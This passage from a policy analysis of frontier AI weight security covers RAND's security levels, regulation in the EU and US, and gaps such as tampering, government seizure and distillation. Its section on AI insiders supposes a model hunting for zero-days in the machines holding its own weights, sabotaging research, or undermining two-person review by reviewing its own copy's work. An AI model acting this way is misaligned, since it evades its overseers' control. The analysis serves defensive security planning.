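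Attempts with free models are cheaper still. Vals paid $2 to $3 per attempt with DeepSeek, so the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest attacker would pay for more than 300. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 95 percent. Real attempts on one company wouldn't be independent, because they would mostly fail for the same reasons. The National Cyber Security Centre also found current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. Still, RAND's scores for amateurs date from mid-2024 and are probably too low for attacks on software.

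AI also weakens a basic defence, installing software updates quickly. Mozilla publishes some changes to Firefox's code before the finished update reaches users. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reports giving these changes to GLM-5.3, which worked out the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. RAND's Level 3 allows two days to install the most urgent updates, but an attack like this could be ready before the update is released. The attacker would still have to get an employee to visit a malicious web page and then reach the weights from that employee's computer.

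Defenders benefit from the same abilities, and a frontier developer can use its best model to defend its own systems before anyone outside has anything similar. Free models help too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

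These changes affect the levels unevenly. A company might now need some of Level 3's software controls to stop the lone professional that Level 2 was designed to stop. Bribery, burglary and planting employees haven't become easier in the same way, so the case for guards and vetting has changed much less. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates. A company that had done everything Level 2 calls for would have fixed most of those weaknesses.

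### Why the decision has to come before the evidence

A developer can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists, and by then it is too late to start on the buildings or chips needed to protect it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Thiergart and colleagues also cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only a year or two from autonomously building its next generation. Their target for making Level 5 possible is 2028 or 2029.

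If OpenAI met its March 2028 target for an automated researcher and Level 5 became available at the end of 2029, the model would go without that protection for 21 months. Reaching Level 5 takes 30 months on the optimistic timeline, so a developer would have had to start in September 2025 to be ready by March 2028. One that starts in January 2027 would be 16 months late. The protection is needed even before March 2028, because the last checkpoints from training are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

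OpenAI's date is a company goal and could easily slip. If it slipped by two years, a developer that starts in 2027 would have enough time, but nobody can know in 2027 whether it will.

A developer can reassign staff much faster than it can construct buildings. In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to a person who spoke to The Indian Express. A developer that misses the date for Level 5 could therefore still have Level 3 in place by March 2028. It could also keep its most valuable model in a small isolated environment or delay training it.

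### Waiting or starting now

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. For weight security, the case for waiting is that the Level 5 draft still has large gaps, suitable chips don't exist, and AI is changing what attackers can do. A developer that builds now might spend billions on the wrong protection and, if its research slows, lose the lead it wanted to protect.

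The case for starting early is that a developer can cancel a building project but can't recover stolen weights. Suppose early preparation costs $3.2 billion, a tenth of the price of the Abilene site, and there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous abilities will arrive before a late starter is ready. If having the security in place by then would cut the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent, early preparation pays for itself when a theft would do more than $40 billion of damage. If the chance of early arrival is only 5 percent, that threshold rises to $160 billion.

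The two positions are closer if a developer separates the slow steps from the expensive ones. Negotiating with chip makers and designing a site cost little compared with construction, and doing them first keeps an early date possible. The developer could then commit the large sums when its models reach a level of ability well below the dangerous one.

That early warning has to come well in advance. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unassisted doubles roughly every eight months. Over 30 months, that is a 13-fold increase, or 38-fold at the faster rate Lyptus Research found. If research ability grew at similar rates, a developer worried about models that could do a month's work alone, or about 160 hours, would have to start building protection 30 months earlier, when models could do between 4 and 12 hours' work. Cyber tasks are an imperfect guide to research,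 but OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had already reached 10.5 hours on them in Lyptus Research's tests.

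## Security levels in law, regulation and industry standards

Developers still decide for themselves how much protection a model needs and by when. The main American and European rules that mention model weights don't require developers to reach a particular RAND level. Some require developers to disclose their security practices, and others require them to set a security goal and meet it. A law could also require a specific level, such as RAND's Level 3.

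The type of rule determines what a regulator can check. Suppose a developer promises "appropriate" security but leaves the decryption keys for its weights in readable files. Under a disclosure rule, a regulator can do little, because the promise is too vague to break. If the rule requires the developer to set its own security goal, and the developer chooses to keep out criminals, the regulator can argue that such careless key storage won't achieve that goal. If the rule sets a named security level with a list of controls, an inspector only has to compare the key storage with the list.

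### Europe's code and the missing SL3

The European Union lets developers set their own security goal, within limits. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

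The Act doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its third draft, from March 2025, would have required signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 goal or an equivalent. In the final text, each signatory defines its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, which must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

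Criminals and insiders are also the attackers in RAND's Level 3, so the code kept much of the draft's ambition even though it dropped the label. But RAND aims for a system that will likely stop them, while the code doesn't specify how likely a developer must be to stop them. A developer could also claim that it didn't expect a state to attack, and the Commission would have to show that it should have.

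The code lists measures such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of where they are stored, screening staff and getting outside security reviews. A signatory may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. Each signatory must also explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet its security goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. Officials can therefore use RAND's security levels to compare companies, even though no company has to reach a particular level.

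Models less capable than one anyone can download are exempt, which fits the argument that a thief gains little from them. Anthropic signed the code, although its ASL-3 standard doesn't aim to protect against insiders who can access the weights. The code's wording leaves unclear whether a security goal that excludes those insiders is sufficient. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that its protection is adequate in some other way.

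### What California and New York make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum standard for that security and requires no independent audit.

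A developer must follow what it publishes, and each violation can cost up to $1 million, which gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises that two people will approve every access request, an investigator can look for a request that only one person approved, whereas a promise of "strong access controls" is much harder to break.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's approach and does not require independent audits. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

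In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign state had copied its model and was quietly using it for research wouldn't have to report the theft. Signatories of the European code have to report serious security breaches, including exfiltration of weights, within five days. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would also count exfiltration by itself as an incident.

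Congress may limit what states can add. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A summary that one of its sponsors released on November 19 would instead keep state laws that are stricter than the federal rules. Only the second version would let a state require Level 3 security for model weights. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may move faster than Congress, despite the Democrats' new majorities in both houses.

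### Washington's export rules and voluntary standards

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May, two days before companies had to comply. The rule could have limited where developers stored copies, but thieves would have ignored the licence requirement.

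Export controls may have returned in a narrower form. Mills (2026) claims in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed licences to export its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. The article appeared on a minor news site, so the claim needs confirmation from the department or the company.

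In response to the AI Action Plan's call for high-security data centres, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239) on July 27, 2026. In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) name model theft as a major threat and say that established standards for AI data centre security are lacking. They consider it very important to sort data and weights by the protection they need, but they don't propose categories or levels.

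The draft's advice is also general. For example, it suggests that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enter and leave, but gives no rate. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, buildings, supply chain and staff to a related project, so a company could follow all of its advice and still be poorly protected against break-ins. Guo and Tomlinson describe the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so these gaps are less surprising than they would be in a finished standard.

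A more specific document may come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that helped to write the draft. At NIST's July workshop, Tomlinson presented CAISI's framework for an AI data centre security standard in the same session as the talks on RAND's Level 3 standard and the Level 5 draft. The agenda doesn't indicate whether the framework will have levels. The "AI" in the centre's name has since been changed to "Super Intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

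A voluntary NIST document can become binding through a contract. Federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP already require contractors to use NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* suggests that NIST's new draft could become binding in the same way once it is final. The law firm Wiley Rein, which published the paper, has an interest in making the draft sound important because it sells advice on responding to NIST, but the SP 800-53 requirements do support the paper's suggestion.

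On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The controls mainly concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mention models hacking other systems, but not theft of model weights.

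An auditor working under the accord might therefore never test how well the weights are protected. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies' audits could be impossible to compare. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they could adopt RAND's Level 3 standard at those meetings.

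Other federal efforts deal with testing models before release. An executive order of June 2 directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to new models for up to 30 days, and ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the scheme in August but still hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on November 10, would make such reviews compulsory. The National Security Agency would check models for dangerous cyber and weapons abilities, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A review before release comes too late to protect checkpoints saved during training.

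The table shows what each text would let an official check about weights:

| Text | Status | Type | What an official can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure | Whether the developer follows its published practices |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclosure | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and code | Act enforceable; code voluntary | Self-set goal | Whether the goal is adequate and the measures meet it |
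| White House accord | Voluntary | Self-set controls | Nothing; a private auditor checks the controls |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Voluntary draft | General advice | Nothing, unless a contract adopts it |
| RAND's Level 3 standard | Voluntary | Named level | Each of 262 controls, if a law or contract adopts it |

### What makes a security rule work

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (RAND, 2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues compare American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the power grid, payment cards and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They conclude that a regime needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement.

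Self-regulation failed most clearly at verification. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care companies to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, which even RAND's Level 1 requires for sensitive systems. The department now makes many contractors hire independent assessors.

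An assessor also needs adequate tools. In tests, some of the scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies could pass with serious weaknesses. A scanner would be even less useful against a bribed engineer. Checking a frontier developer properly would require people who can examine the interfaces to the weights and attack the defences to test them.

The small number of frontier developers should make this easier. The health department's regime covers more than a million organisations, and at one point it had only 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000. With 60 investigators, a regulator could assign five to each of a dozen AI developers. It would still have to compete with developers for scarce specialists.

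A regime also needs legal authority to enforce its rules. The power industry ran a voluntary security regime for years, but some companies didn't follow it. In 2005, Congress gave the industry body power to penalise them. The government can no longer enforce its security programme for chemical plants because the law behind it expired in 2023.

Regulators in these industries seldom impose the harshest penalties. They usually give a company a deadline and a plan for fixing the problem, and can impose a fine or suspension if it doesn't. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence, which the plant can't operate without. Losing a government contract is a weaker threat, because a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere can give up the contract.

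By these standards, California has legal authority and penalties but little verification, while the White House accord has outside auditors but no penalties. The European Commission can legally demand information and impose fines, but its requirements leave much to judgement. These differences don't show which approach protects best, and Mitch and colleagues couldn't compare the regimes' security results because too little public data exists. Few of their interviewees worked at AI laboratories at the time.

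One proposal outlines three compliance regimes for AI. In the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, whose goals would include protection against nation-states. Government inspectors would visit sites and try to break in, and they could suspend a company's operations. The second regime would apply only to companies that want federal customers, and an industry group would run the third. Both of these would be voluntary and would burden companies less, but strict requirements could discourage companies from joining, especially those with the weakest security.

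### Should a law name a level?

The best argument for naming a security level is that it would let outsiders compare companies. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon don't specify which attackers their security tiers are meant to stop, so their promises could mean Level 2 or Level 4. A legal requirement to reach Level 3 would give customers, investors and regulators a common reference. It would also be harder to weaken quietly than a company's own policy.

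Companies would also share the burden more equally, which would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, at least among a country's own developers. Mitch and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to neglect security when they trust that their peers must meet the same standard.

The same security requirement can be a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. RAND's 2024 list for Level 3 includes a security team of at least 24 people, which would be nearly half the staff of a 50-person start-up. Small defence contractors already complain that security rules keep them out of government work. A law could exempt small companies, as California's does, but a dangerous model is just as useful to a thief if a small company made it.

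Opponents can reasonably object that the levels aren't ready to be written into law. RAND published its detailed Level 3 standard only in August 2026, and AI keeps changing what criminals can do. If Congress enacted the 2024 list's two-day deadline for critical updates, the deadline could stay in force for years after attackers became faster. The government once went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants no longer found it relevant.

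A fixed list also encourages box-ticking, as RAND conceded in 2024. But a security manager told RAND's researchers that the detailed rules for classified contracts were easier to understand and follow because they left little to interpretation. As a compromise, the payment card industry and the European code let companies replace a listed measure if they can show that the alternative achieves the same objective.

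The last objection is that disclosure can help attackers. If a public register showed that a developer had reached only Level 2, a criminal gang would know to look for an employee to bribe, because that level doesn't cover insiders. California lets developers remove details from their published frameworks to protect their security. A regulator could similarly publish only whether a company had met its legal minimum. The regulator's own files would describe every developer's weaknesses, so they would need strong protection too.

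Most of these objections are weaker if the law names the attackers to be stopped and a technical body keeps the list of controls up to date. The EU's third draft came close to this by requiring RAND's SL3 goal without requiring every measure on RAND's list. Such a requirement looks feasible for SL3, because criminals and insiders threaten every developer and auditors now have specific controls to test. A law requiring SL5 today would demand chips nobody makes and staff checks a private company can't carry out.

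## What graded levels measure badly or leave out

A law that names a security level has the same weaknesses as the scale that defines the level. Some objections to RAND's levels could be met by only adding a second scale or a clearer label, but others, if correct, would make the highest level pointless.

### One number for different attackers

RAND's scale ranks attackers by strength, but attackers also differ in kind. Level 3 covers both angry employees and crime syndicates. Neither a company with excellent software security and no staff vetting nor one with careful vetting and outdated software reaches Level 3, so both get the same result. Anthropic's ASL-3 also has no exact place on the scale, because the threats it covers don't include employees who can access the weights.

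RAND accepts that combining funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale is a simplification. It argues that companies and policymakers need some ranking of attackers to match security to models as they become more capable, and it advises companies to adjust when the attackers they fear don't fit a class. Such adjustments work for a security team planning its own defences, but less well when a law or contract refers only to the level number. Without changing the rest of the framework, a company could report one level against outsiders and another against insiders, with the lower one as its overall level.

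### Lists without security, goals without checks

A company that meets 261 of the 262 controls in RAND's Level 3 standard scores 99.6 percent, but a thief may need only a forgotten copy of the weights that the missing control would have found. Even a perfect score shows only that the company follows a policy, and the policy may not cover every route to the weights. If a standard instead sets a goal without listing controls, such as stopping organised criminals, any company can claim to meet it and outsiders can't check.

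RAND's reply is to use both a list of measures and a goal. Auditors can inspect the listed measures, and a red team can test whether the system achieves the goal. But if companies may replace a listed measure with an equivalent one, a company that finds isolation too burdensome has an obvious incentive to claim that something much weaker is equivalent. Experts would struggle to settle that claim on paper, because they disagree about which measures contribute most. The company should have to let a red team attack the substitute. This objection is a reason to improve audits, at least at the levels where a red team can realistically imitate the attacker.

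### Why nobody can test Level 5

Suppose a company hires red teams as capable as a crime syndicate, and all 14 of their independent attempts fail. The true chance of success per attempt is then probably below 20 percent, because at 20 percent all 14 would fail only about 4 percent of the time. At $1 million per operation, RAND's upper budget for this class of attacker, the tests would cost $14 million.

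The same test at Level 5 would need 14 operations, each lasting years and using up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. The testers would also need methods that only a few intelligence services have. Waiting for real attacks wouldn't show whether the security works either, because a state that stole the weights would probably keep the theft secret.

A company can still test parts of the system. A red team can start inside the isolated network and try to get data out, which saves the years it might take to break in. Engineers can check whether the bandwidth limit holds and try to open sample chips. These tests can reveal a problem, but even if every defence holds, a state might still combine attacks in a way nobody tried or use a method only it knows. RAND gives many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

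An inspector could therefore confirm that a company has built the Level 5 measures and that no test has defeated them, but nobody could certify that the system would survive a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording is that someone "could plausibly" claim it would, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence could support.

### How far the experts disagreed

RAND's experts disagreed only about details of Level 3, such as whether to add or remove a few measures. But their views on Levels 4 and 5 ranged from believing that the Level 3 measures were enough against every attacker to believing that no system would ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority state operation.

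The experts gave fairly similar answers about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about bribery, break-ins, supply chains and eavesdropping, which academics study less and fewer attackers use. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from a lack of public evidence. RAND doesn't report how many experts held either extreme view, so each could be the view of a sizeable group or of only one or two people.

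Both extreme views weaken the case for paying for Level 5. If Level 3 is enough, the extra money is wasted. If nothing stops the strongest attackers, Level 5 fails at its main purpose, although it would still hinder weaker attackers. Suppose a developer gives each view a 20 percent chance of being right, and thinks that otherwise Level 5 would cut the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent. The expected reduction is then 24 percentage points instead of 40. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, Level 5 is worth $2.4 billion instead of $4 billion, which could still exceed its extra cost.

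One demanding definition of state-proof security requires an 80 to 90 percent chance that the weights are not stolen for two years while stealing them is among a leading cyber power's three highest-priority cyber operations. If the risk is the same every month, the monthly chance of theft has to stay below about 0.9 percent to meet the 80 percent target and about 0.4 percent to meet the 90 percent target.

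Optimists think Level 5 roughly meets this target, though a model that greatly speeds up AI research might soon need even more protection. Pessimists think no measures, RAND's or others, could protect a file in daily use that well for two years. The necessary isolation and supply-chain rules could practically shut a company down, so pessimists also expect companies to refuse them or adopt inadequate substitutes. They think the effort would be better spent on limiting the damage after a theft.

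Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can run a test that would settle the question. If the pessimists are right, Level 5 is not achievable, and no change to the list would make it so. The lower levels could still be achievable because their attackers are much weaker. Even the state operations in Level 4 have only a hundredth of the budget of those in Level 5. But a developer that agreed with the pessimists would have a good reason to delay or avoid training a model that only Level 5 could protect.

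### Tampering and sabotage

RAND focuses on theft, so it mostly leaves out a model's integrity (keeping it free of unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping it working). IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that integrity gets too little attention. Market forces already encourage companies to keep their models available, and work such as RAND's covers secrecy to some extent. A company notices an outage immediately but may never notice a hidden instruction that makes the model work in somebody else's interest.

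Some of the best defences against theft do little against tampering. Limiting outbound bandwidth, for example, makes it harder to steal terabytes of weights, but it won't stop a saboteur, who may need to make only a small change to them. Once a model is finished, the developer can detect changes by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original. Detecting tampering is much harder during training, when the weights are supposed to keep changing.

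Measures that keep weights secret can make sabotage easier. Level 5 rules out recovering a lost encryption key, so a saboteur who destroys the key locks the company out of the model.

Later work, including Nevo's proposed national sprint and the draft standard for Level 5, has a wider aim. In that draft, Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned training data as malicious code. They also require a developer to record which version of its detection software screened each piece of data. The developer can then rescreen the data when the software improves, though a model may already have learned from the bad data by then.

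Integrity needs its own levels because a company could be at Level 4 against theft but only Level 2 against tampering, which a single grade would not show.

### When the developer's own government is the thief

RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret. A developer's own government may not need a zero-day exploit if it can order the company to hand over the weights or send police to take them.

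Government help with Level 5 could increase this risk, because officials who help design the defences, vet staff or run the building also learn how to get around the security.

The best reply is that courts and legislatures, not a company's security team, decide when a government may lawfully take a model. Even so, a security rating should state which governments it leaves out. A developer with data centres in five countries has five host governments, at least four of them foreign, and each could use legal powers or force against the site on its territory. More security measures wouldn't solve this problem, so the framework should state its limits more clearly.

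### When the insider is an AI model

An AI model could combine an insider's access with a state hacker's skills, and none of RAND's attacker classes describes that combination well. For example, a model at OpenAI's Critical threshold could look for zero-days in the machines that hold its own weights.

Controls designed for people are also harder to apply to AI agents. A model has no past employers or foreign contacts for a company to check. RAND limits one kind of access to 100 people but doesn't specify how many AI agents may have it. Two-person approval offers little protection if one copy of a model writes a change and people rely on another copy to review it.

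Thiergart and colleagues leave specific measures against such models to a later version of their draft. For now, the draft relies on the overlap with defences against states. That seems reasonable for theft, because a hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever is sending it. It is less convincing for sabotage, because a model assigned to do research could spoil the results without breaking any access rule.

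The framework could add AI insiders as a separate class of attacker, with their own feasibility scores and tests. Waiting for a later version is risky if developers are already using models to do research inside the protected network.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Securing a model's weights also doesn't protect most of the know-how behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the idea before publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, though they wouldn't have gained a model to run.

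Such ideas can save a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year behind needs nearly three times as much computing power for the same result. Stealing the methods could close that gap if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

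RAND's separate levels for research know-how largely answer the objection that security levels for weights don't cover it. Companies then have to specify which scale they mean, because a company could reach "Level 4" for weights and still have a researcher who might reveal the next training method in conversation.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is harder to fit into the framework, because the attacker uses the same service as ordinary customers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a September warning, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese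 government's knowledge.

Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 gigabytes, roughly 1 percent of what a public AI service would send 100 million users in a day at ten pages each. A bandwidth limit low enough to block that much text would also keep the service from working.

RAND's Level 3 limits requests per account, which does little against someone who can keep buying accounts. The accused companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and used grey-market intermediaries, known as transfer stations, to hide where the requests came from.

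Some details in the warning are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. They also list GPT-5 as a source for R1 and V3, which first came out before it, though later updates to those models might explain this. These discrepancies don't disprove the broader accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

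According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), signs of distillation include accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest giving suspected distillers less useful answers or a weaker model without telling them. The agencies also say the distillers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 100 million users, 100,000 customers would get worse service and might never know why.

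Political warnings may not help much either. In April, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. He was right about at least one of them if, as the September warning says, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out after the April accusation.

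Weight security is still useful despite distillation, because a distilled model is usually an imperfect copy. Kimi K3, for example, fell well short of the best closed models in the tests on Chrome flaws. Outsiders also can't distil a model that a developer uses only internally, unless they get hold of its answers. But for a public model, strong weight security protects only the abilities that a thief couldn't copy by asking the model questions. A developer should discount the abilities that can be copied this way before deciding how much to spend on guarding the weights.
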